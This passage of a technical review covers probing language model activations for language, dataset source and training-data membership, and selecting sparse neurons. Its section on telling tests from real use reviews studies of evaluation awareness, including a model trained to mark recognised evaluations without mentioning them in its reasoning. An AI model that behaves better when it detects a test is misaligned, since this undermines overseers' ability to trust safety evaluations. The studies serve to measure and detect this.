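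At intermediate layers, probes identified language with 96% to 99% accuracy in MetaCLIP-2 but only 71% to 83% in SigLIP-2. These probes also used the vector at a single position. A proposed explanation is that SigLIP-2's bidirectional attention spreads the language signal over many positions. If so, averaging over tokens might close much of the gap.

### Erasing the language direction

Both encoders match images to captions much better in some languages than in others. Given an image, MetaCLIP-2 ranked the right caption first 84% of the time in French but only 22% in Swahili. This may be because information about language crowds out information about meaning. Averaging a caption's vectors across six widely used languages seemed to support this explanation. It raised the success rate from 78.1% to 95.5%, perhaps by cancelling out the language information.

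Han and colleagues tested the explanation with LEACE, a method for erasing a label from a set of vectors. LEACE works in three steps:

1. Transform the vectors so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
2. Find the directions in which the languages' average vectors differ. For 13 languages there are at most 12.
3. Remove all variation along those directions, then undo the transformation.

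As a formula, this is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where $W$ performs the transformation in step 1, $W^{+}$ undoes it, $P$ projects onto the directions from step 2, and $\mu$ is the overall average. All languages then have the same average, so the gradient argument above applies and a trained linear classifier can only guess. Centring has the same effect, but LEACE applies one formula to every text and doesn't need to know its language. It also changes the vectors as little as possible.

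The erasure worked, lowering the language classifier's accuracy to between 3% and 5%. (This is below the 7.7% expected from guessing, which can happen because the authors fitted the eraser on one set of captions and tested it on another.) But it hardly affected how often the encoders ranked the right caption first:

| Vectors | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
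|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 21.7% |
| After LEACE | 77.5% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 21.6% |
| 12 random dimensions removed | 78.2% | 43.6% | 63.0% | 21.8% |

Removing the language directions had about the same effect as removing 12 random dimensions. If those directions had been crowding out meaning, removing them should have helped, especially in languages with little training data. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that the linear language signal is a symptom of the problem, and they found the cause earlier in the network. Replacing the vector at the end of a Swahili caption with the one from its English translation, three blocks before the output, raised success from 22.1% to 69.1%.

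This is good evidence against crowding out, but the test could hardly have detected another way in which the language direction might matter. If all the candidate captions are in one language, they share the same shift $v$. The score of a caption $t$ for an image $i$ is then roughly

$$i \cdot (t + v) = i \cdot t + i \cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every caption, so removing it leaves the ranking almost unchanged. But when the query and the candidates are in different languages, the shift can move a sentence away from its translation. This may be why centring helped multilingual BERT find translations.

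The erasure also covered only linear information. The authors tried to remove nonlinear traces of language as well, but the result was inconclusive.

Studies of text embeddings have found that language information is easy to remove without much harm. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), erasing language with LEACE left it no longer linearly separable in document vectors and never made the vectors worse at matching translations. But LEACE only equalises the average vectors of the languages it was fitted on. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) applied it to sentence vectors from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences in the fitted languages became mixed, while those in other languages stayed somewhat clustered by language.

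A language direction may still play a causal role in other tasks, such as writing in French, even if it is irrelevant to choosing a caption. Lopo and colleagues could switch the language in which Qwen2.5-0.5B answered by adding the difference between two language vectors at its middle layer.

### What high accuracy reveals

A probe can succeed even if the model has no abstract language variable, meaning a signal for "this text is French" that stays the same whichever words indicate the language. These scores are therefore weak evidence that models contain such a variable.

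Token counts alone can probably identify French very well, and each token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore be detecting much the same token counts as a probe on the embeddings. We should expect high accuracy at every layer by default, so a sharp drop would be more informative.

Some languages are even easier to identify because of their script. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* notes that Thai is the only language in its data with Thai script, so the script alone could identify it. An average over 200 languages combines easy cases like this with hard ones, such as closely related languages that share an alphabet.

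Kim and Lee argue that models distinguish languages by more than surface features. They compared the probe's weight vector for each language with the vectors the model uses to predict tokens, and assigned each token to the language whose weight vector was most similar to the token's. At the layer where they assigned the most tokens to French, only about 1% of those tokens counted as French. The shares for Spanish and German were similarly low. For Chinese, the share was 16.4% in models with a substantial amount of Chinese training data and 3.9% in mostly English ones.

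However, the test recognised French, Spanish and German tokens by their accents and other special characters. It would not count an unaccented word such as "les" as French, so the low figures are partly due to the counting rule. The models also have different vocabularies, so some of the gap for Chinese may come from how many Chinese tokens each vocabulary contains.

Words spelled the same in two languages, such as "table" and "question" in French and English, would allow a stricter test. If a probe can identify the language from the vectors of such words alone, it must be using information from the context, because the tokens are identical. That information could still be just a trace of a nearby word such as "les", copied by attention. To find out whether the signal depends on particular words, one could train a probe on texts with some function words and test it on texts with others.

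Theory also suggests why linear separability may reveal little about a particular model. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) study models that give identical next-token probabilities but represent text differently inside. In one example, they add the question "Is the text written in English?" after each text and consider whether a linear boundary separates the texts for which the model's most likely next token is "yes" from those for which it is "no". They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do.

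In such cases, linear separability follows from what the model predicts, regardless of how a particular network computes those predictions. The theorem concerns the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, so it doesn't directly cover averages at intermediate layers. Real models also never produce exactly the same probabilities.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Earlier work on Llama-2, whose training data is mostly English, suggested that it passes through English internally even when translating between two other languages. Bayazit and colleagues tested whether this conclusion depends on how one determines the language of a hidden state, meaning the vector at some layer and position. They studied up to 12 models and 27 languages with three methods:

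- The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, as though it were the final one, and checks the language of the resulting words.
- The tuned lens does the same after a learned correction that predicts the final hidden state from the intermediate one.
- A Gaussian mixture model describes the hidden states of each language's texts as a cloud of points, then calculates which cloud a new hidden state most likely belongs to.

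When translating between non-English languages, Llama-2 still gave fairly high probabilities to English words at intermediate layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, two more multilingual models. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the methods often gave different results for the same hidden states. The logit lens put far more weight on English, while the tuned lens and the mixture model favoured the language of the question.

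These answers can all be correct. Suppose that halfway through a French text, a hidden state is the sum of a large component shared by most French text and a smaller one that makes the English word "flower" likely. The mixture model compares the whole vector with vectors from other texts, so it identifies French. The logit lens measures only which words the vector makes likely, so it finds English. The tuned lens may indicate French because its correction is meant to approximate the final layer's output, where the model is about to write French.

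Bayazit and colleagues also examined versions of OLMo-2 7B saved during training, starting from about 210 billion training tokens, and found that the two kinds of method rarely agreed at any stage. The mixture model separated the languages clearly from the earliest of these versions, while the language signal in the decoded words strengthened over roughly the first 20% to 30% of training. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions, which often uses mostly English data, had little effect on the results.

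A linear probe for French and the mixture model both learn from the language of the input. Near-perfect probe accuracy shows that the model represents the input language, but the model could still predict its next word by way of English. An English word under the logit lens doesn't prove that the model depends on English either. Testing this would require removing the English component from the hidden state and checking whether the French answer gets worse, an experiment that Bayazit and colleagues leave open.

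## What probes for dataset source have shown

A classifier has to infer which dataset a text came from using clues in the text, whereas the text's language is apparent to anyone who knows it. Some clues are in the topic and vocabulary; for example, patents describe inventions, and court opinions cite statutes. Others are formatting, such as the "Q:" and "A:" markers in The Pile's Stack Exchange texts, or by-products of the software that converted web pages to plain text. A probe for source can use any mixture of these, so its score is harder to interpret than the same score for language.

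### Domain clusters and source neurons

The first evidence came from clustering without labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Aharoni and Goldberg averaged the vectors that models such as BERT produce for the tokens in each sentence, then grouped the averages by similarity. The groups largely matched the sentences' domains, such as law, medicine and film subtitles. Unlike a linear probe, clustering can't learn to ignore dimensions unrelated to domain, so domain is probably one of the main ways these averages differ.

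Gurnee and colleagues looked for single neurons that identify nine subsets of The Pile, and found several in Pythia 6.9B. Their main example responds to US patents. Because an average hides which tokens a neuron responds to, they also recorded the activation on every token and compared the same token in different contexts. The patent neuron responded more strongly to some tokens inside patents than to the same tokens elsewhere, so it must use information from the surrounding text rather than only recognising patent vocabulary.

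It is less clear what that information is. The Pile's patent subset contains only the background sections of US patents, so the neuron could be responding to patents in general, to formal descriptions of technical problems, or to a stock phrase earlier in the text. The "US patent neuron" is named after the label used to find it, and the feature it detects may be broader or narrower than that label.

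### How much of the label is in the text

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, measured how well a classifier can identify which dataset a text came from. In their main experiments, they replaced the output layer of a 160-million-parameter transformer with a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on 160 million tokens from each dataset, rather than probing a frozen model. The resulting accuracies show how much information about the source is in the text, but they don't show how much of it an ordinary language model represents.

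With six sources (C4, CommonCrawl, arXiv, GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange), the classifier was right 98.25% of the time. Most of these are easy to tell apart, since GitHub is code and arXiv is research papers. C4 and CommonCrawl are harder to tell apart because both consist of web pages. The test set had equal numbers from each source, so even if every error fell on these two, the classifier would have been right on about 95% of their texts.

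Mansour and Heckel then tested datasets that other teams had filtered from CommonCrawl in similar ways, by selecting a language, using simple rules to discard poor pages and deleting duplicates. On three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the classifier's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To find out which traces it used, they altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier on each version, with guessing now giving 50%.

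| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word frequencies only (bag of words) | 63.45% |
| Original, judged by two machine learning researchers | 63% |

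Having GPT-4o-mini rephrase every sentence lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, so exact wording contributes little. Removing the formatting lowered it by 15 points, but the classifier still did much better than chance, so vocabulary and content must differ too. The bag-of-words result probably understates the role of vocabulary, since that method is weaker than a fine-tuned transformer and also uses less of the text. The two researchers had looked at only a few examples of each dataset before judging 50 texts from each, so their 63% doesn't measure how well people could do with practice.

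Some traces come from a single processing decision. The program used to extract the text of DCLM-Baseline, another web dataset, often puts a blank line between sentences. Classifiers distinguished this dataset from each of six others with 97% to 99% accuracy, but they distinguished C4 from the web portion of Dolma with only 69% accuracy.

Classifying text by dataset required little prior knowledge of language. On C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, a network trained from random weights reached 71.6% accuracy, about 3 points less than the pretrained one. Among pretrained networks with 25 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy varied by about half a point.

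Longer texts were easier to classify, and joining several texts from the same dataset helped even more. Accuracy on joined texts of 2,048 tokens was 95.2%, about 10 points higher than on single documents of similar length. This gain fits the formula for the effective number of tokens, because tokens from different documents share less noise than tokens from one document. The joined texts also resembled the classifier's training inputs, which may explain part of the gain. Joining several of The Pile's short Wikipedia or PubMed texts to fill a window therefore makes those sources easier to identify than sources with one document per window.

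### What a source probe adds

For sources as different as patents and code, a probe's near-perfect accuracy reveals little about the model, because a classifier that sees only the text would do about as well. Probes on similar web datasets can be more informative, but they need better baselines. For example, the 63.45% from bag of words would be too low a baseline for a probe on averaged activations. Bag of words ignores line breaks, but a language model represents them as tokens, so they affect the average. A fairer baseline counts all tokens, including those for spaces and line breaks.

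A low score can be misleading too, since two datasets may contain some of the same kinds of text. Mansour and Heckel describe two datasets, X and Y, that both mix the same two kinds of text, A and B. Suppose a share $p$ of X and a smaller share $q$ of Y is of kind A. Even a classifier that recognises A and B perfectly can do no better than assign every A to X and every B to Y, so with equal numbers of texts from X and Y, its accuracy is

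$$\frac{p + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

If A makes up 70% of X and 40% of Y, the limit on accuracy is 65%, so a probe that scores 64% is nearly as accurate as possible. In practice nobody knows the limit, but the accuracy of a well-trained text classifier is a lower bound on it.

Mansour and Heckel ran one test with a frozen model, training only the final linear layer to distinguish C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. Its accuracy was 33.18%, no better than guessing. The network's activations may still contain the information, because the test used only the last layer, which serves to predict the next token, and didn't average over tokens. Word frequencies alone separate C4 from FineWeb to some extent, so a probe on averages from earlier layers should beat chance.

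A language model may also represent source because doing so helps it predict the next token. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each of seven web datasets and another on an equal mixture of them. On DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on that dataset had a perplexity of 32.3 (lower is better), while those trained on the other six scored between 45.4 and 57.2. The mixed model scored 33.4, although only a seventh of its training text came from that dataset. This model may infer the source from the beginning of a text and adjust its predictions, and a source neuron would be useful for that. But it could also just continue local patterns, such as blank lines between sentences, without identifying the source.

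### Telling tests from real use

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that source neurons could help a model detect whether an input comes from its training distribution or from a test. They called this a minimal precursor of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but they didn't test the suggestion. Later studies have examined a related ability called evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that a prompt is part of an evaluation and not a request from a real user. A model with this ability could behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use.

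In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They subtracted the mean activation for deployment prompts from the mean for test prompts and used the difference as the probe's weights. They scored each prompt by averaging over its tokens. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

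These baselines are weak, since neither uses the words of the prompt. The authors also chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset on which they measured the score, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high. A similar study of many open models, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), used that dataset both to set its threshold and to measure performance. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their probe gave test-like scores to some real users' maths questions, which look like benchmark problems. This suggests that the probe was partly detecting benchmark-like text.

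Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this explanation with texts whose format did not match their label. Both probes used the last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. A second, "paired" probe also trained on casual texts labelled as evaluation and on user requests that another model had rewritten in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as evaluation.

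| Texts | Origin | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual texts from a benchmark | MuTual, first line of each dialogue | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting the template's format rather than the style of the writing. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

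Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but the data allow another explanation. Every text labelled as deployment came from ShareGPT, and every text labelled as evaluation came from one of four other datasets. A probe that detects ShareGPT's content in either format would get the same results. The first line of a MuTual dialogue is an ordinary conversational remark with little to indicate a test, so classifying all of them as evaluation looks more like detecting a dataset than a test. Training on some datasets and testing on others, with several datasets in every cell of the design, would help separate the two explanations.

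In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer evidence against the format explanation. They trained probes on one set of evaluation and deployment prompts, then tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the rewording made one model's own answers about whether it was being tested much less accurate. So these probes don't depend on exact wording. But a reworded prompt keeps its topic, and a probe trained and tested on one collection can learn features peculiar to that collection. Probes built from separate contrasting prompts reached an AUROC of at most 0.86 on the same collection. The paper also reports a best AUROC of 0.622 on Devbunova's crossed data, but this is for the models' own answers, not for a probe.

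Matched pairs are one way to remove topic and format differences from the training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style and length, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. A probe built from such pairs can't learn to separate datasets, but it might learn to detect words such as "benchmark". If the data used to evaluate the probe takes all its real-use prompts from one dataset and all its test prompts from others, even a probe with clean training data can score well because of differences between the datasets.

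All these studies take the label from the origin or framing of the prompt, which doesn't show whether the model recognised that particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain a label for each prompt by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Dataset source was a poor substitute for this label, since the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% for HarmBench, a safety test, and 14.8% for WildChat, a set of real conversations. The sign is also an imperfect measure of recognition, because it follows cues typical of exam questions and not suspicions about a request's purpose.

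Donnelly and colleagues then used ten probes, built on the original model, to predict the sign from activations at single positions before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. It reached 0.794 on WildChat but was close to chance on two of the others. On the fourth, a reasoning benchmark, it scored 0.850, but every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Each score compares prompts within a single dataset, so information about which dataset a prompt came from cannot improve it. This may be why the results are much lower than in studies that compare one dataset with another.

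### Detecting training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model was trained on a particular text, for instance to check for copyrighted material. A probe meant to detect membership can easily detect a text's source instead, because the training texts and the texts they are compared with often come from different periods or collections.

*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) averaged activations over all tokens and trained a classifier at each layer of Pythia and GPT-Neo models. It calls the classifiers linear probes, but they are small neural networks. In several of its datasets, the members date from before a cutoff and the non-members from after it. The table compares the classifiers' AUROC with that of heuristics by Das and colleagues, which use the text but not the model.

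| Dataset | Activations | Text heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| Gutenberg | 0.98 | 0.964 |
| Temporal wiki | 0.93 | 0.799 |
| ArXiv, one month | 0.93 | 0.684 |
| Temporal ArXiv | 0.86 | 0.756 |

On the first two datasets, the activations added almost nothing to what could be learned from the text alone. They did better on the other three, but that isn't good evidence of membership either, because a classifier on averaged activations can learn any difference in vocabulary between the two periods, while the heuristics are simple rules. The right comparison is with a text classifier trained on the same examples.

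Altering training articles to make non-members keeps the dates matched, but the alterations can introduce another confound. In *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025) took news articles from August 2017 that they treat as training data, and made non-members by altering half of them. They translated the articles into French and back, replaced some words, or had a model rewrite them. Their method uses individual neurons rather than a linear probe. From 100 examples of each class, it finds neurons that fire at least 1.5 times as often for one class as for the other, then classifies a new text by which group is more active. On OPT-6.7B it reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.718 for an earlier method.

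However, the members are articles in their published form and the non-members are machine-altered, so the neurons may be responding to the alterations. A good control is to repeat the test on a model that trained on neither version. If the score stays high, the method is detecting a difference between the texts. Pythia could serve as an approximate control, although Tang and colleagues treat it as having trained on these articles. The news collection isn't among the 22 listed sources of The Pile, Pythia's training data, but some of the articles may have entered through its general web pages. Another option is to take non-members from The Pile's held-out split, which has the same sources and dates as the training data. Discarding held-out texts that overlap with training texts then requires care, because the remaining texts will contain more unusual phrases than the members do.

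## Finding the neurons that carry the label

A dense probe for French gives a weight to every neuron in a layer, so a good score doesn't reveal whether one neuron carries the label or thousands share it. K-sparse probes, which use at most $k$ neurons, can distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues built them in five steps:

1. Average each neuron's activations over each text.
2. Compare each neuron's mean on French texts with its mean on the other texts, and keep the 1,024 neurons in the layer with the largest differences.
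3. Select $k$ of these neurons.
4. Fit a new logistic regression to the selected neurons alone and score it on held-out texts.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$ and for every layer.

Step 4 needs a new fit because the larger probe's weights depend on neurons that the smaller probe lacks. Step 3 is the hard step because there are so many subsets to choose from. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion triples. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so researchers mostly use approximate methods.

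### Ways to select the neurons

The cheapest shortcut ranks neurons by the difference between class means, the same quantity as in step 2:

$$s_j = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \bar{a}_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} \bar{a}_{ij}\,\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on text $i$, $P$ is the set of French texts and $N$ is the set of all other texts. The absolute value keeps neurons that are less active on French than on other languages, since these neurons are just as useful to a probe.

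This score ignores how much a neuron's activation varies within each class. A neuron that averages 2.0 on French and 1.5 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1, scores higher than one that averages 0.10 and 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the second separates the classes far better. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them.

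Mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label can detect relationships that a difference in means misses. Suppose a neuron's average activation over a text is always 0.5 for French texts, and is 0 or 1 equally often for other texts. The class means are equal, but the activation determines the label. A linear probe on this neuron alone can't separate the classes, however, because no single threshold separates 0.5 from both 0 and 1. Estimating mutual information for continuous activations is also slow.

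All three scores measure each neuron separately, so they can miss neurons that are only useful together. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on French and Spanish and 0 on the other seven languages, while neuron B is 1 on Spanish and 0 on the rest. Subtracting B from A gives a perfect French detector. But B's score for French is only 0.125, because it is active on one of the eight other languages, so many less useful neurons could rank above it.

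L1 selection evaluates the neurons jointly by training a dense probe with a penalty of $\alpha\sum_j |w_j|$ instead of the usual penalty on squared weights. It then ranks neurons by the size of their weights. A squared penalty's pull toward zero weakens as a weight shrinks, but the L1 penalty's pull stays constant, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The neurons with the largest weights are not guaranteed to be the best subset.

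Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, removes neurons in stages. To see how performance depends on $k$, the number of neurons a probe uses, they trained a probe on 256 neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained on them, and continued down to one neuron. Each run requires one regression per stage and produces a probe for every value of $k$ along the way. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best set of $k$ neurons, because a neuron that drops out never returns.

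Their other new method, optimal sparse probing, can prove that it has found the best subset. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

with at most $k$ weights different from zero, where $y_i$ is 1 for French texts and −1 for others. The cutting-plane algorithm that solves this problem first trains a classifier on one subset. From the result, it calculates a lower bound on the loss that any other subset could achieve. It then tries the subset with the lowest bound, which yields another set of bounds, and stops when no untried subset could beat the best one so far.

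The proof covers only the training loss at one strength of regularisation, and only the neurons the algorithm considers. To keep the algorithm feasible, Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after 60 seconds. It often reached the time limit when $k$ was large, so many of its results have no proof.

The table shows test F1 scores at the best layer, averaged over models and features.

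| Selection method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

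The mean difference finds a single neuron as well as any other method and is more than a hundred times faster than optimal sparse probing. At these speeds, one run for each of 100 features at each of the 146 Pythia layers would take a little over an hour with the mean difference and about nine days with optimal sparse probing. Methods that consider neurons jointly outperform the others as $k$ grows, as the example of neurons A and B suggests, but only by 1 or 2 points. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using a fast method to find promising layers and neurons, and an optimal one to check and improve the result.

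Random neurons do surprisingly well. This may be partly because all the experiments started with the 1,024-neuron filter. If this one did too, the "random" neurons were already among the most promising in their layer.

The best of many neurons can also score well by chance. With 100 texts per class, the best of 8,192 independent neurons that contain no information about the label would typically show a difference between classes of almost 0.6 standard deviations on the training texts. With the full Europarl collection, the difference would be below 0.1. Testing on held-out texts reveals such neurons in either case, but with a small dataset, one of them is more likely to be selected instead of a neuron that carries the label.

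### A good ranking or a good classifier?

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of a probe that uses the top $k$. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warn that this accuracy depends both on how well the method ranks the neurons and on how well the classifier uses them. They studied multilingual BERT in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector, not MLP neurons. They paired two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes normally distributed activations, with several rankings, including random and reversed ones.

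In roughly half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better because it memorised words, which is a strength of the classifier and not of the ranking. In other combinations it did worse because the activations didn't fit its Gaussian assumption.

Comparing rankings with the same classifier avoids this problem. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear classifier was more accurate with small sets of neurons chosen by the Gaussian ranking than with sets chosen by its own weights. With larger sets, the ranking from its own weights worked better. The table above also compares selection methods with the same classifier, since Gurnee and colleagues refitted logistic regression after each method.

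### Redundant neurons

The sparsest accurate probe can leave out neurons that carry the label just as well. Here are the average activations of four invented neurons on four texts:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French speech | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Another French speech | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Spanish speech | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| German speech | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
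| Difference between class means | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A 1-sparse probe selects neuron 1 and labels every text correctly with a threshold of 0.45. Adding neuron 2 can't improve a perfect score, so a researcher looking for the smallest accurate probe would report that neuron 1 carries the label and omit neuron 2.

Iterative pruning solves this by deleting each neuron the probe selects and searching again. Without neuron 1, the probe selects neuron 2, which also labels every text correctly. Without either, it selects neuron 3, whose best F1 score is 0.8 because its activation on the Spanish speech falls between its activations on the two French speeches. The drop suggests that only the first two neurons are specific to French, while neuron 3 may respond to Romance languages.

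Redundancy also complicates ranking by weight, because a squared penalty splits weight evenly between identical signals. Two identical neurons might each get a weight of 1 where one alone would get 2, so a less useful neuron with a weight of 1.2 would rank above both. If adaptive thresholding goes straight from three neurons to one, it keeps the less useful neuron. If it goes to two first, retraining gives the remaining copy a weight of about 2, and the copy is kept in the next step. Removing neurons gradually is therefore safer, especially when few are left.

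Missing a duplicate matters most when the researcher goes on to ablate the neuron, since the one left behind may do the same job.

### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used 1-sparse probes on averaged activations to find what they call context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text and mostly inactive elsewhere. One neuron in Pythia 70M, the smallest model, responds to French. Another, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B (1B.L6.N3108), responds to Go code. The paper shows 21 more examples for languages, programming languages and dataset sources.

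To rule out neurons that respond to something narrower, such as French nouns, the study recorded the activation on every token and, as with the patent neuron, compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron is active on it only in Go code. This suggests that context neurons help the model interpret tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text.

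The activations of these neurons don't exactly match the labels. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments, and the French neuron also fires on French names in texts in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues believe these neurons are monosemantic but stress that proving it is extremely difficult, because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

Most of the context neurons are in middle layers. This makes sense because the network needs some attention layers to collect evidence from the rest of the text, and layers near the output probably do more to choose specific tokens. A neuron in an early layer could still get a good 1-sparse score just by responding to common French tokens such as "les".

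Language also seems a poor candidate for superposition. A neuron can detect a phrase such as "social security" from two tokens, so its activations with and without the phrase are clearly separated. Evidence for French builds up from many small clues, so the feature behaves more like a continuous quantity. If it shared neurons with other features, a weak signal for French would be hard to distinguish from interference.

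### Larger models

Across the seven Pythia models, single neurons and small groups of neurons detected programming languages and facts about people better as the models grew. Detection of parts of speech and compound words changed little, and some of the simplest features, such as whether a token contains digits or capitals, took fewer neurons to detect in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that model size has two opposing effects on how well the best single neuron predicts a feature. Larger models can learn rarer features and dedicate neurons to them, which improves prediction. They can also split a broad feature into finer ones, which worsens it. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The best single neuron in the larger model then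 predicts "all capitals" less accurately, even though the model represents more detail. The accuracy of a 1-sparse probe for is_french would decline in the same way if a large model split French into legal, literary and conversational French.

Some of the improvement could also come from having more neurons to choose from. Pythia 6.9B has 43 times as many as Pythia 70M, so its best match should be somewhat better even if model size has no effect on how features are organised. The paper includes a baseline of probes trained on $k$ random directions in each layer, but this doesn't remove the advantage of searching more neurons.

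### When one neuron is not enough

If the best single neuron for French has a mediocre F1 score but three neurons together do very well, there are three possible explanations. French could be in superposition. It could be a union, where each neuron detects a different subset of French texts. Or it could be a composition, where each neuron detects a broader feature and French is the overlap.

Precision and recall help tell them apart. The following calculations assume that 11% of texts are French and that each neuron is either on or off.

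| Explanation | What each neuron responds to | One neuron | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | A different third of French texts, and nothing else | Precision 1.00, recall 0.33, F1 0.50 | F1 1.00 |
| Superposition | All French texts, plus an unrelated 10% of others | Precision 0.55, recall 1.00, F1 0.71 | F1 0.996 |
| Composition | All French texts, plus a related 10% of others | Precision 0.55, recall 1.00, F1 0.71 | F1 0.996 |

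The three-neuron probe works in the last two rows because a text in another language activates all three neurons only one time in a thousand, if their errors are independent. In a union, by contrast, only one of the neurons is active on each French text. Gurnee and colleagues used this difference for athletes. Separate neurons responded to names from separate sports, and only one was active for each athlete, so a probe for "is an athlete" needed several neurons without any superposition. (These turned out to be mostly neurons for the sports themselves, except that the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.)

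Neurons fire together in both superposition and composition, so co-activation doesn't distinguish the two. Text about a living female footballer would activate neurons for "living", "female" and "football" together, just as a feature in superposition activates all its neurons. The best clue is what else each neuron responds to. A neuron that also responds to Spanish and Italian text probably detects a broader feature, while one that also responds to chess notation and recipes is polysemantic.

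A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several alternatives, including features with perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For instance, a layer with two neurons could represent French as (1, 1) and legal text as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but the layer has no more features than neurons, and a 2-sparse probe can separate them without interference. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, and a probe for one label cannot show that a layer has them.

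### Finding language neurons without a classifier

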